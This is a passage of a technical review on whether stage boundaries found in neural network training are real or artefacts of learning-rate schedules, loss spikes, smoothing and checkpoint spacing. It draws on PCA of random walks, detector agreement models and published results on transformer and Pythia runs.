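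The learning rate also affects the correlation between the excess loss at successive steps. In the quadratic model with a curvature of 1, this correlation is (1 − η)², so it rises from 0.81 to 0.98 when the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A noise model fitted before the learning rate was cut would therefore be wrong afterwards.

Smoothing creates correlation even in independent noise. Many logging tools plot a running average that keeps 90 percent of its previous value at each point. This reduces the visible noise from 0.02 to 0.0046, so the uncorrected formula would give a z-score of about 26, although the smoothed curve contains no new information. The running average also needs about seven points to show half of a sudden drop, while a centred average starts to fall before the drop happens.

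Resampling a loss curve at evenly spaced points in log time can hide a late drop from a test for a change in the average. Changing only the time axis to a log scale has no effect, because the test uses the order of the points, not their spacing. In a run of 100,000 steps with a drop at step 80,000, resampling at 50 points per factor of ten would leave about five points after the drop. The z-score could then be no higher than 2.7, however long the flat stretch before the drop, and PELT would miss the boundary. Averaging all the raw values around each resampled point would reduce the noise and could make the drop detectable again.

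#### One spike, two changepoints

A loss spike that recovers fully has two edges, so PELT may report two changepoints for one event. Suppose two points in the middle of a 100-point curve are 0.1 above the rest. Marking both edges lowers the error term by 49 and adds 18.4 in penalties, so PELT marks both. A simpler search that adds one split at a time would find neither, because no single split lowers the error term by more than about 1.

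If the loss settles at a new level after a spike, the number of changepoints the test reports depends on the shortest segment the analyst allows. With a minimum of ten points, a two-point spike can't be its own segment, so the test may report only one changepoint, for the lasting change in level. This can happen when a spike occurs near the start of learning-rate decay, and either the spike or the decay could then explain the changepoint.

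### Turning points in a random walk

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) calculates the curves that PCA produces from a *random walk*, a path in which every step goes in a random direction.

If a space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on the path is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on the distances between the points, so nearly every such walk gives the same curves. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

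(1/k) × cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the total variance is 6/(π²k²). The first three components therefore account for about 61, 15 and 7 percent.

The first component moves steadily in one direction. The second reverses once, halfway through the walk, and the third reverses after one third and two thirds. A rule that marks every peak or trough would find three boundaries. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the components matched the predicted curves very closely. With momentum added, the components are still cosines as long as the walk is long enough.

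The turning points also depend on which part of the run the analyst includes. Leaving out the second half of a random walk moves the second component's turn from 50 to 25 percent of the original length.

Hoogland and colleagues cite this result and related work by Shinn (2023). They recommend treating such curves as the null hypothesis, so a turning point alone is not evidence of a developmental event. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) caution that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

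The stricter rule of Hoogland and colleagues, which requires a *form*, would reject the turns of an ideal random walk. The walk's second component plotted against its first is a parabola, whose only vertex is at the halfway point. The third component plotted against the first has no curvature at that point, so no circle fits it. A form is therefore evidence against an ideal random walk, but it does not show what caused the bend.

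Turning points can also come from small differences in timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a paper about recordings from brain cells, considers cells that all produce the same signal z(t) with slightly different delays. For cell i, with strength aᵢ and time shift τᵢ, the response is approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of the signal. The same calculation applies to a network that learns many answers along the same S-shaped curve, some slightly earlier than others. One component would then peak where the curve is steepest, in the middle of a single change rather than at a boundary between two stages. A lower learning rate could stretch the curve and delay the peak.

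### The learning-rate clock

A changing learning rate moves the turning points of a random walk. Suppose each training step moves the outputs by the learning rate η times a random vector whose average size stays constant. The expected squared distance then grows by an amount proportional to η² per step. Elapsed time for the walk is therefore the running sum of squared learning rates:

S(t) = η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₜ²

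If checkpoints are evenly spaced in S, each interval adds the same expected squared distance, as in the original random walk. The cosine formula still applies, with t/n replaced by S(t) divided by its final value. The second component turns when S reaches half its final value.

At a constant learning rate, S reaches half its total after 50 percent of the steps. Under a linear decay to zero, the share of S completed after a fraction x of the steps is 1 − (1 − x)³, which reaches one half at x = 1 − (1/2)^(1/3), or after about 21 percent of the steps.

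Most analysts do not space checkpoints evenly in S. With even spacing in steps, a decaying run has many late checkpoints that barely differ, and these pull the turn later. To find it, let g be a function of x that is zero at both ends of the run and satisfies

g″ + μη²g = 0

for some constant μ. The solution with exactly one zero inside the run corresponds to the second component, which turns at that zero. The table gives the results for several schedules without warmup. All the values are calculated.

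| Schedule | Turn with checkpoints evenly spaced in S | Turn with checkpoints evenly spaced in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear decay to zero | 43% | 49% |
| One division by 10, halfway through | 25% | 32% |
| Linear decay to zero | 21% | 31% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 20% | 29% |

Spacing the checkpoints logarithmically moves the turn even at a constant learning rate. If they cover a thousandfold range of steps, the turn comes after about 25 percent of the run instead of 50 percent.

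The turn need not coincide with a schedule event. If the learning rate drops once, halfway through the run, the turn comes well before the drop because PCA uses the whole path. Without the drop, the turn would have come at 50 percent of the run. An analyst who looked only for boundaries near the drop would wrongly conclude that the schedule was not involved.

The path slows down when the learning rate drops. The smooth motion along each component is proportional to η² per step, so dividing the learning rate by ten makes it a hundred times slower. Steady movement in one direction is proportional to η, so it becomes only ten times slower. In either case, a rule that detects plateaus could mark a boundary at the drop.

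If the outputs return to where they were after a loss spike, the spike may leave no trace in widely spaced checkpoints, although a checkpoint saved during the spike can appear as a sharp excursion from the trajectory. If the outputs stay displaced, the spike adds one large step to the trajectory, and any component that captures this step will jump at the spike.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a smooth bend look sharp. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found a sharp point in the trajectories of several language models, but Hoogland and colleagues saw a smooth bend there when they used more checkpoints.

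#### What the clock assumes

The calculation requires gradient noise of constant strength and outputs that always respond to the weights in the same way, but training can violate both conditions. Gradients often shrink as a network fits its data, so the walk can slow down even at a constant learning rate. Doubling the batch size halves the noise variance, so the variance of the walk grows half as fast. With Adam, the size of the updates also depends on the running average of squared gradients.

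Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model with 10,000 weights on synthetic data and found that its steps shrank exponentially. A random walk whose noise variance decayed at the fitted rate gave PCA plots very similar to the model's. This supports the idea that step size shapes the trajectory, but the study did not test the learning-rate clock or isolate the effect of a schedule.

### Does training resemble a random walk?

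Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps, lowering the learning rate linearly to a tenth of its initial value over most of the run. The variance of the components resembled that of a random walk with drift, which combines random steps with steady movement in one direction. The first component had more variance than in a pure random walk, especially at the end of training. The resemblance to a random walk weakened later in the run.

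At a constant learning rate, steady drift adds a straight line in time to the path and increases the first component's share of the variance, but the second component can still have a false turning point halfway through. A large share for the first component is therefore evidence of directed movement, but it does not show that the turn marks a new stage.

The pull towards a minimum also makes training differ from a random walk. In a quadratic valley with curvature h and learning rate η, the weights roughly follow a random walk for about 1/(ηh(2 − ηh)) steps, until this pull balances the noise. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 5 steps for a curvature of 1 and 50,000 steps for a curvature of 0.0001. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore expect the flattest directions to dominate PCA plots of the weights in a long run.

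This kind of wandering may affect output trajectories less. Near a good fit with a squared-error loss, moving the weights a distance w along a direction with curvature h changes the outputs on the training data by about w√h. The weights wander longest in the flattest directions, where movement changes the outputs least. This makes the random-walk model less convincing for outputs than for weights.

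#### Evidence from output trajectories

The shares of variance that Hoogland and colleagues measured in their output trajectories do not rule out a random walk. The table compares these measurements with calculated values.

| Trajectory | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, constant learning rate (calculated) | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Random walk, linear decay to zero, checkpoints evenly spaced in steps (calculated) | 65% | 14% | 6% |
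| Language model outputs (measured) | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression network outputs (measured) | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The language model's three shares are all close to the random walk's, while the regression network differs mainly in the second. These comparisons are rough because checkpoint spacing also affects the shares, and a path with real stages could produce similar shares.

The curves over time provide better evidence. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the first four components of each trajectory beside those of a simulated random walk. The random walk's components resembled cosines throughout, but many of the networks' components did so only during certain stages.

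The timing of the language model's two forms is harder to interpret. They came at steps 7,000 and 17,700 of 50,000, or 14 and 35 percent of the run. With checkpoints evenly spaced in steps, a random walk would turn at 33, 50 and 67 percent. The later form is close to the 33 percent turn, but the earlier one doesn't match any of the three. Denser checkpoints early in the run would move the random walk's turns earlier.

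Hoogland and colleagues also examined what the forms represent. The first favours predictions that begin a new word, and the second gives extreme scores to positions where an earlier sequence repeats. The second form also comes shortly after the stage in which the model developed heads for continuing repeated sequences. These patterns are hard to explain as random drift. They show that the trajectory reflects something the model learned, but they do not establish that the learning changed at the turning point.

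### Trajectories over short windows

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) analyses windows of about 10 to 30 successive weight updates instead of the whole run. Each window forms a matrix with one update per row. The matrix's singular values measure the amount of movement along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Xu looks for a gap between the strongest directions and the rest, and links its opening or closing to transitions in learning. Grokking occurred in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without it, and changes in the gap preceded it every time.

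Xu argues that noise is negligible in these windows, which would be evidence against a random walk. Xu compares the smallest singular value with a threshold for detecting a signal, ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4), where p is the number of weights, W is the number of updates and ν is the noise per weight. The measured values were about 9 to 300 times the threshold.

This comparison doesn't rule out noise. Random updates in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so all their singular values are about ν√p. For 160 million weights and ten updates, these values are about 65 times the threshold. Xu's result also concerns weight updates, so it would not show whether outputs follow a random walk.

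The learning rate affects this detector directly because it multiplies every update. Xu defines the gap g as the difference between two neighbouring singular values. If the learning rate falls by a factor of ten and the updates otherwise stay the same, g also falls by a factor of ten. The ratio of the two singular values would not change, except in windows that include updates from both before and after the cut. A decay to zero would close the gap.

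A second indicator in Xu's framework is the tangent kernel's rate of change divided by ηg². Xu associates values far below 1 with plateaus and values near 1 with transitions. If the kernel's rate of change is proportional to the learning rate, a tenfold cut in the learning rate multiplies this indicator by 100, so a plateau with a value of 0.01 would look like a transition.

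## How optimizer events raise agreement between detectors

An optimizer event can affect all four detectors at once, so two of them can mark the same boundary even if their other errors are unrelated. The value of their agreement as evidence of a real transition depends on what caused it and on whether the detectors respond more reliably to optimizer events or to real transitions.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) relies on this kind of agreement. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, using five random seeds, and counted real and misspelled words in samples from each checkpoint. Around epochs 230 to 250, two measures of how evenly words were spread through the text changed abruptly, and the average length of real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.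 They argue that several independent measures point to a genuine transition.

All these measures come from the same generated text, so they can share errors. The methods section does not give a learning-rate schedule, so readers cannot check whether the rate changed at that point. The longer words are direct evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The agreement between the measures adds little to that evidence and does not show why the change happened when it did.

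### Four causal structures

A boundary can fall at an optimizer event for four reasons. One is that the boundary is an optimizer artifact, like one inferred from the drop in curvature after the catapult in the two-weight model.

Agreement between detectors may instead mark a transition that the optimizer event induced. This may have happened in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, where networks learned better features after more catapults. The evidence is clearer that a schedule can determine whether a transition happens during a run. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examines recurrent networks on a memory task where accuracy stays near chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rises sharply. Changing only the schedule turned eight seeds from failures into successes. If the schedule made no difference, eight changes would all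 go in the same direction only about 0.8 percent of the time.

The paper attributes such failures to transitions that come too late. The learning rate decays just when the network might make the transition, and then the run ends.

A schedule can also shift one transition more than another. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies models that generate text by restoring corrupted tokens. These models learn which tokens can occur in a context before they learn how common each one is. Adding a 384-step warmup delayed the first ability until 186.8 million tokens. The model could identify the most common token soon after, at 191.7 million, and rank pairs of tokens by frequency at 255.6 million. With widely spaced checkpoints, the first two transitions could look like one. This control used a single seed, so the exact distances are uncertain.

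Learning can also cause a loss spike. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) explains this with photographs of things against a bright blue sky. Many of them show planes, so a network can reduce its loss by associating sky with planes, even though this raises the loss on the photographs that show other things. As the network's sky feature grows stronger, a small change in the weights has a larger effect on both groups, so the loss curves more steeply. The optimizer's steps eventually overshoot, and the network alternates between predicting "plane" too often and too rarely until the total loss spikes.

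In an 18-layer image classifier trained on full batches, the losses on small groups of images oscillated with growing amplitude before the total loss spiked. The images were selected because their loss changed most in one step, then sorted into groups by eye. The causal explanation offered for this pattern is a conjecture. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also connects progressive sharpening with feature learning. Sharpness rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness, which depends on how the network's internal representations are changing.

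If learning caused the spike, a boundary there reflects something the network learned, but its date may be misleading because the feature had already been growing for some time. According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, the spike itself may also lead the network to rely less on the sky feature or end up in a different loss basin.

Finally, an optimizer event and a transition may coincide by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. All runs used a cosine schedule with warmup. The models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, which is about when *induction heads*, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, formed in earlier research. Warmup ended soon afterwards, around step 2,000. But induction heads also formed in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues,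 which was trained without a learning-rate scheduler, so they can form without a warmup. The two dates may therefore be close by chance, although the warmup could still have affected when the heads formed.

| Structure | What causes what | Is the event a confounder? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer artifact | The event moves the detectors | Yes |
| Induced transition | The event moves the detectors and also causes a lasting change | Partly: the change is real, but the detectors might agree without it |
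| Spike caused by learning | Learning causes the spike, which moves the detectors | No: the spike is a step between learning and the detectors |
| Coincidence | The event and an unrelated transition both move the detectors | Yes: the event could produce the agreement without the transition |

Learning can cause a loss spike but not a schedule event, because engineers set the schedule before the run.

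### A model with 100 windows

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much a few optimizer events can raise agreement between detectors. The modeled run has 100 windows, of which 3 contain a real transition, 2 contain an optimizer event with no lasting effect, and 95 contain neither. Each detector marks a boundary with probability 0.4 in a transition window, 0.9 in an event window and 0.02 in an ordinary window. Within each window, the detectors respond independently of one another.

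The table shows the average number of detections. Two detectors share a detection only when both mark the same window, so the probability of a shared detection is the square of the probability for a single detector.

| Type of window | Number | Detections by one detector | Detections shared by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 3 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Event | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Ordinary | 95 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
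| All | 100 | 4.9 | 2.14 |

Agreement, defined here as shared detections divided by one detector's total detections, is 2.14/4.9, or 0.44. If the two event windows behaved like ordinary ones, each detector would make 3.14 detections and two detectors would share 0.52, so agreement would be 0.17. Two windows out of 100 therefore raise agreement from 0.17 to 0.44 and contain about 76 percent of the shared detections.

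The real transitions contribute almost nothing to this figure. If ordinary windows replace the three transition windows, the run has no stages, but each detector makes 3.76 detections, two detectors share 1.66 of them, and agreement is still 0.44.

#### Why correcting for chance does not help

An analyst might check whether the detectors agree more than they would by chance. If each detector placed its 4.9 boundaries at random, two detectors would share an average of 4.9 × 4.9/100, or 0.24, boundaries. The model's 2.14 shared boundaries are about nine times as many.

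Optimizer events can also easily make the agreement between two detectors statistically significant in a single run. Suppose each detector marks five windows and they have two in common. If the detectors marked windows at random, two or more matches would occur only about 2 percent of the time. Yet both matches could be at optimizer events. The test shows that the detectors' boundaries are related, but it can't distinguish a shared response to the learning rate from a shared response to a new stage.

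Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance, has the same limitation. It is 0 if two detectors agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa is 0.41 in the model and 0.42 in the version without transitions.

A better baseline accounts for the events by keeping each detector's probability at 0.9 in the event windows and spreading its other 3.1 detections at random over the remaining 98 windows. Two detectors would then share 1.72 detections by chance. The model's total exceeds this baseline by only 0.42, compared with 1.90 for the simpler baseline. This excess comes from the real transitions, but it is too small to detect in a single run.

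Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the accuracy of several tests without a definitive test for comparison. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, early studies attributed all correlation between tests to the disease. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which were also correlated for a reason other than the disease. A statistical model that ignored this extra correlation typically overestimated how often those two tests detect the disease, with a median error of 9 percentage points.

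Standard checks identified the correlated pair in only 10 to 12 percent of the simulated datasets and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 50 to 65 percent. These figures do not apply directly to training stages, because the extra correlation was among patients who had the disease, while optimizer events correlate detectors where no transition occurred. Still, they suggest that an analyst may be unable to find a shared cause from the detectors' results alone. Unlike the medical researchers, the analyst can look for one in the schedule and training log.

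### When more agreement means less confidence

In the 100-window model, a boundary from a single detector is real with probability 1.2/4.9, or 24 percent. If a second detector agrees, the probability falls slightly, to 0.48/2.14, or 22 percent. If four detectors agree, it is only about 6 percent.

Suppose each detector independently fires in 40% of transitions, 2% of ordinary windows and 90% of optimizer events. Each additional detector that fires then multiplies the odds of a transition relative to an ordinary window by 20 (0.4/0.02), but multiplies the odds of a transition relative to an optimizer event by 0.44 (0.4/0.9). Agreement therefore quickly rules out random errors, but it also raises the odds of an optimizer event relative to a transition, because the detectors respond to events more reliably.

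*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in other fields. In one example, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element that would show it came from Britain rather than Italy. The test is wrong 30 percent of the time. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the element, and these test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made. If every test on a pot is positive, the probability that it is British peaks at about 95 percent after five tests, then falls to about 62 percent after twenty, because so many positives are more likely for a pot with the added element.

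The same can happen with eyewitnesses. If 1 percent of police line-ups are biased so that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50 to 95 percent. This assumes typical witness error rates.

In these examples, the first few agreeing results raise confidence because failures are rare, but in the 100-window model even the second detector does not raise it, because event windows are almost as common as transition windows and the detectors mark them more than twice as often.

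#### Changing the assumptions

The probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 are assumed, and different values can reverse the result. The table shows the probability that a boundary is real when one, two or four detectors mark it. Each row changes one assumption of the original model.

| Assumption | One detector | Two detectors | Four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 22% | 6% |
| Weak events: probability 0.3 instead of 0.9 | 32% | 69% | 83% |
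| Strong transitions: probability 0.95 instead of 0.4 | 44% | 62% | 65% |
| Event windows removed | 39% | 93% | Above 99.9% |

More agreement between detectors is evidence for a real stage if they respond more strongly to transitions than to optimizer events. Detectors might respond only weakly to a gradual cosine decay, but they would probably respond strongly to a sudden tenfold cut in the learning rate. Their response also varies between transitions. The change that Hong and Hong report was not apparent in the loss curve, so a loss changepoint test would probably have missed it.

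Removing the event windows has the largest effect, but it also discards any transitions that the events caused. Suppose one of the two events caused a lasting change and the detectors still marked it with probability 0.9. Then 60 percent of the shared detections would be real instead of 22 percent, but all the averages in the model would stay the same, so agreement between the detectors cannot distinguish the two cases.

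The 93 percent figure also depends on the detectors' errors being independent in ordinary windows, which they may not be if the detectors use the same checkpoints and batches. *Triangulation in biomedical research* warns that methods can agree because they share a bias, which may come from the data. If half of one detector's false detections in ordinary windows coincided with a false detection by the other, the figure would fall to 34 percent.

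#### Agreement between methods with different biases

Epidemiologists have a stricter standard for agreement, called *triangulation*. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. By this definition, applying several statistical methods to the same dataset isn't triangulation, since they can all reproduce the same confounded answer. Four detectors applied to the checkpoints of one run can similarly agree because they share a confounder.

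Agreement between methods is more convincing if their known biases would push the results in opposite directions, so Lawlor and colleagues recommend stating the expected direction of each bias. This suggests recording whether a detector's curve rose or fell at a boundary, which a list of boundary dates leaves out. For example, reduced displacement would raise the estimated local learning coefficient, so it cannot explain a fall in the estimate at a cut in the learning rate.

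### Seeds and schedules

Researchers often repeat a training run with different random seeds, which change the initial weights, the order of the data or both. This can expose boundaries caused by randomly timed loss spikes, because the spikes occur at different steps in different runs, but not boundaries caused by a schedule that every run shares. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* states the general principle that combining estimates from the same method can remove some error but not a consistent bias.

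The 100-window model illustrates the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose an analyst accepts a boundary only if two detectors agree on it in at least three of ten seeds.

- If each run has two spikes at random times, a given window without a transition passes with a probability of about 0.0005. Across all 100 windows, the rule would accept a false boundary in about one experiment in 20.
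- A real transition that always falls in the same window passes with a probability of only 21 percent, because two detectors share it in just 16 percent of runs. If its timing varies between seeds, it passes less often.
- A schedule event at the same step in every run passes more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The rule removes nearly all boundaries due to random spikes, but it also misses most real transitions and keeps the schedule events, so the most reproducible boundaries in this example are false.

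Some spikes also recur across seeds. If the learning rate becomes too high near the end of warmup, many runs may spike then. Runs whose seeds change only the initial weights see the data in the same order, so an unusual batch could disturb all of them at the same step.

Results from van der Wal and colleagues show both sides of this asymmetry. They used a statistical model to sort every checkpoint into one of five states, based on properties of the weights such as their average size. Most runs passed through the states in order. Only two runs, both of the 410-million-parameter model, returned to an earlier state, and comparing seeds made these runs easy to identify. They were also the only two with loss spikes.

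The shared schedule is harder to rule out. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every seed, about when warmup ended. The checkpoints there were 1,000 steps apart, so the exact step could still have differed between seeds. A separate measure of how much the networks' internal representations changed between checkpoints also peaked around step 2,000, and van der Wal and colleagues note that it "roughly follows the learning rate schedule".

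However, the end of warmup does not explain the first change of state at every model size. In the three smaller models, this change came at about 5,000 to 7,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that early changes of state may be too consistent across seeds to show whether they are connected to the formation of mechanisms such as induction heads. They suggest that answering this may require experiments that intervene in training.

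## Published stage boundaries set against their training schedules

A basic check on a published boundary is whether the learning rate was changing at that step. If the rate was constant throughout the run, a schedule event cannot have produced the boundary. If the rate was changing, the schedule may have produced the boundary even far from any schedule event, because a rate that rises or falls for thousands of steps can bend a curve at any point during that period.

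### A language model trained at a constant learning rate

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the optimizer settings for both of their networks in the latest version of their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained the two-layer language model for 50,000 steps using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and no scheduler. The model's estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) levels off at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. Schedule events cannot explain any of these stage boundaries because the learning rate was constant.

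Randomly timed loss spikes are also an unlikely explanation for the stages, because the first four appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues compared, and those runs differed in initial weights and batch order. The last stage split in two in three of the runs, but the estimates late in training are noisy, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split.

Adam's updates can change in size even when the learning rate is constant. At the setting used here, β₂ = 0.999, its running average of squared gradients mainly reflects the last 1,000 or so steps. If gradients are largest at the start, this average would fall and updates would grow over roughly the first 1,000 steps, which could explain the first boundary at step 900. A one-layer model also has a boundary at step 900, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the one-layer model would go through the same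 adjustment.

The model's behaviour is better evidence for the boundary at step 900. Around that step, its predictions came closest to those of a *bigram* model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. They were then only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible bigram predictions. Afterwards, the model began to use token positions and became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. The one-layer model changed in the same way at the same step.

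The third stage, from step 6,500 to 8,500, needs more caution. The estimated LLC fell only slightly, and a shift of about 0.07 nats in the loss gap could explain the fall. Hoogland and colleagues also report a noticeable bump in the loss after this fall and after a similar one in the one-layer model. The bump could be an optimizer event, but the word can also describe a stretch where the loss temporarily falls more slowly, and the training log would show which it was.

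Even a real boundary may not mark the start of its associated change. The attention heads that later continued repeated sequences began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Attention to the previous token then rose through the third and fourth stages, so the boundary at step 8,500 falls in the middle of that development.

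Choices unrelated to the optimizer can also make a boundary more or less visible. The model used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which makes individual bigrams more common. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent.

### A regression network trained on a one-cycle schedule

The second network learned to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with Adam. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly for the rest of the run. They found stage boundaries at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000.

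The table compares these boundaries with the schedule. Its second and third columns are calculated, not measured. The second assumes that the learning rate started and ended near zero. The third adds up the learning rates up to each boundary and expresses the total as a number of steps at the peak rate.

| Boundary | Learning rate, share of peak | Equivalent steps at the peak rate | Other statistics that show the boundary |
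|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4%, rising | 2 | Loss |
| 40,000 | 16%, rising | 3,200 | Loss |
| 126,000 | 50%, rising | about 31,800 | Probably the Hessian |
| 320,000 | 72%, falling | about 185,000 | None reported |

None of the boundaries falls on the learning-rate peak, the only sharp corner in the schedule. The third boundary comes almost exactly halfway up the rise, but this is probably a coincidence, because the rise is linear and nothing changes at its midpoint.

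The schedule could still have influenced all four dates. The first 1,000 steps add up to only two steps at the peak rate, so the network would probably have reached the first boundary much sooner at a higher constant rate, provided training stayed stable. This total depends heavily on the exact starting rate. If the schedule started at 4 percent of the peak, a common software default, the same 1,000 steps would equal about 42 at the peak rate.

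The last boundary is the hardest to separate from the schedule. The estimated LLC fell by 12.3 in the third stage and by 44.1 in the fourth, then rose by 3.56 in the fifth. The learning rate stayed above half its peak throughout the fourth stage. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates led to lower LLC estimates, and displacement from the minimum can also lower them. The schedule alone might therefore produce a fall while the rate is high and a small rise as it declines. However, the reversal came 70,000 steps after the learning rate peaked, and displacement along steep directions should respond faster than that.

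Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the fall in the LLC also has a structural explanation. During the third and fourth stages, many weights in the final *layer normalization*, a component that rescales the network's internal signals, shrank to zero. Once such a weight is zero, some later weights no longer affect the output, which makes the loss landscape more degenerate. Training used no weight decay or dropout, so the optimizer or the architecture must have driven the weights towards zero.

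An induced transition therefore remains possible. Larger steps amplify gradient noise, which may have pushed the weights towards a more degenerate solution. During these two stages, the network became worse at regression problems with unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones, which is consistent with a lasting change.

All five regression runs went through the same five stages at nearly the same times, but they shared a schedule. The language model, which had no schedule, varied more between runs late in training. The shared schedule could explain the similar timing of the regression runs, but regression is also a much simpler task than language modelling, so the contrast is only suggestive.

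#### The disagreement with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC of the regression network with the trace and largest eigenvalues of its Hessian. At first, all these statistics rose. Around step 20,000, curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. Both then fell in the first part of the third stage, until curvature began to rise again around step 120,000, about one checkpoint before the LLC boundary at step 126,000.

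They conclude that three of the four boundaries don't show up in the Hessian, because its largest eigenvalues obscure the finer changes in degeneracy that affect the LLC. The comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the confounding argument, in which one schedule event bends every curve at the same step. Neither detector marked a boundary at the learning-rate peak.

But the disagreement does not show which detector was correct. Saying that the Hessian "missed" three boundaries assumes that the LLC's boundaries are the real ones. The turn in curvature at step 20,000 may be a real event that the LLC did not detect. The weights in earlier layer-normalization modules began to shrink about halfway through the second stage, which is also roughly step 20,000 on a linear axis.

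The schedule could still have affected both detectors even though they disagree, because a gradual change in the learning rate can affect two statistics at different times, as cosine decay does with excess loss and the stability threshold. In this run, the learning rate rose from the start until step 250,000, which lowered the threshold. This could have contributed to the fall in curvature after step 20,000, but it cannot explain why curvature rose again at step 120,000. Because the network used Adam, the plain Hessian does not have to follow the threshold in either case.

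The language model would be better for comparing the two detectors because its learning rate was constant. If curvature had turning points at that model's LLC boundaries, the learning-rate schedule could not explain the agreement.

### Boundaries in the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints from each training run, so several groups have looked for stages in the same runs. The models trained for 143,000 steps, with a linear learning-rate warmup followed by cosine decay. The warmup is usually given as 1 percent of the run, or 1,430 steps, but van der Wal and colleagues put its end around step 2,000. The difference hardly matters here because no public checkpoints exist between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

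Some studies count tokens instead of steps. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) labels the final checkpoint as 286 billion tokens, which works out to 2 million tokens per step. The table converts the main dates using this rate and both estimates of the warmup.

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate if warmup lasts 1,430 steps | Learning rate if warmup lasts 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
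| 64 | 128 million | 4% of peak | 3% of peak |
| 256 | 0.5 billion | 18% of peak | 13% of peak |
| 512 | 1 billion | 36% of peak | 26% of peak |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 70% of peak | 50% of peak |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | Just past the peak | Peak |

#### A changepoint at step 256

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information appears from one layer of a network to the next. At each layer, Rahbar uses a simple classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Rahbar then plots the classifier's accuracy against the layer number and fits an S-shaped curve, whose steepness is the index. A high value means the information becomes readable within a few layers.

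Rahbar computed the index at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and ran PELT on the results. The algorithm found one changepoint, at step 256, where the average index rose from about 40 to 66. Warmup ended well after step 256, so its end cannot have caused the change. But the learning rate was rising throughout this period, and it doubled from each checkpoint to the next because the early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

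A gradual trend could also have produced the changepoint at step 256, so it does not establish that anything sudden happened. Step 256 is the middle one of the 19 checkpoints, and PELT ignores the spacing between them. If the index had risen by the same amount from each checkpoint to the next, the best split into two constant levels would have put the boundary at step 256 or 512.

PELT found no significant changepoint in Pythia-1.4B. The index was as high as 291 between steps 256 and 1,000, fell almost to zero by step 4,000 and stayed low. Rahbar suspects that the extreme early values come from fitting S-curves to noisy data. But the same model averages about 176 in Rahbar's comparison of finished models, so the index must depend heavily on the tasks and settings used.

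#### A jump between steps 256 and 512

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a change at nearly the same time, but in Pythia-1.4B, where Rahbar found no changepoint. The two results therefore do not confirm each other in the same model.

Song and colleagues describe how each layer represents a document with two numbers:

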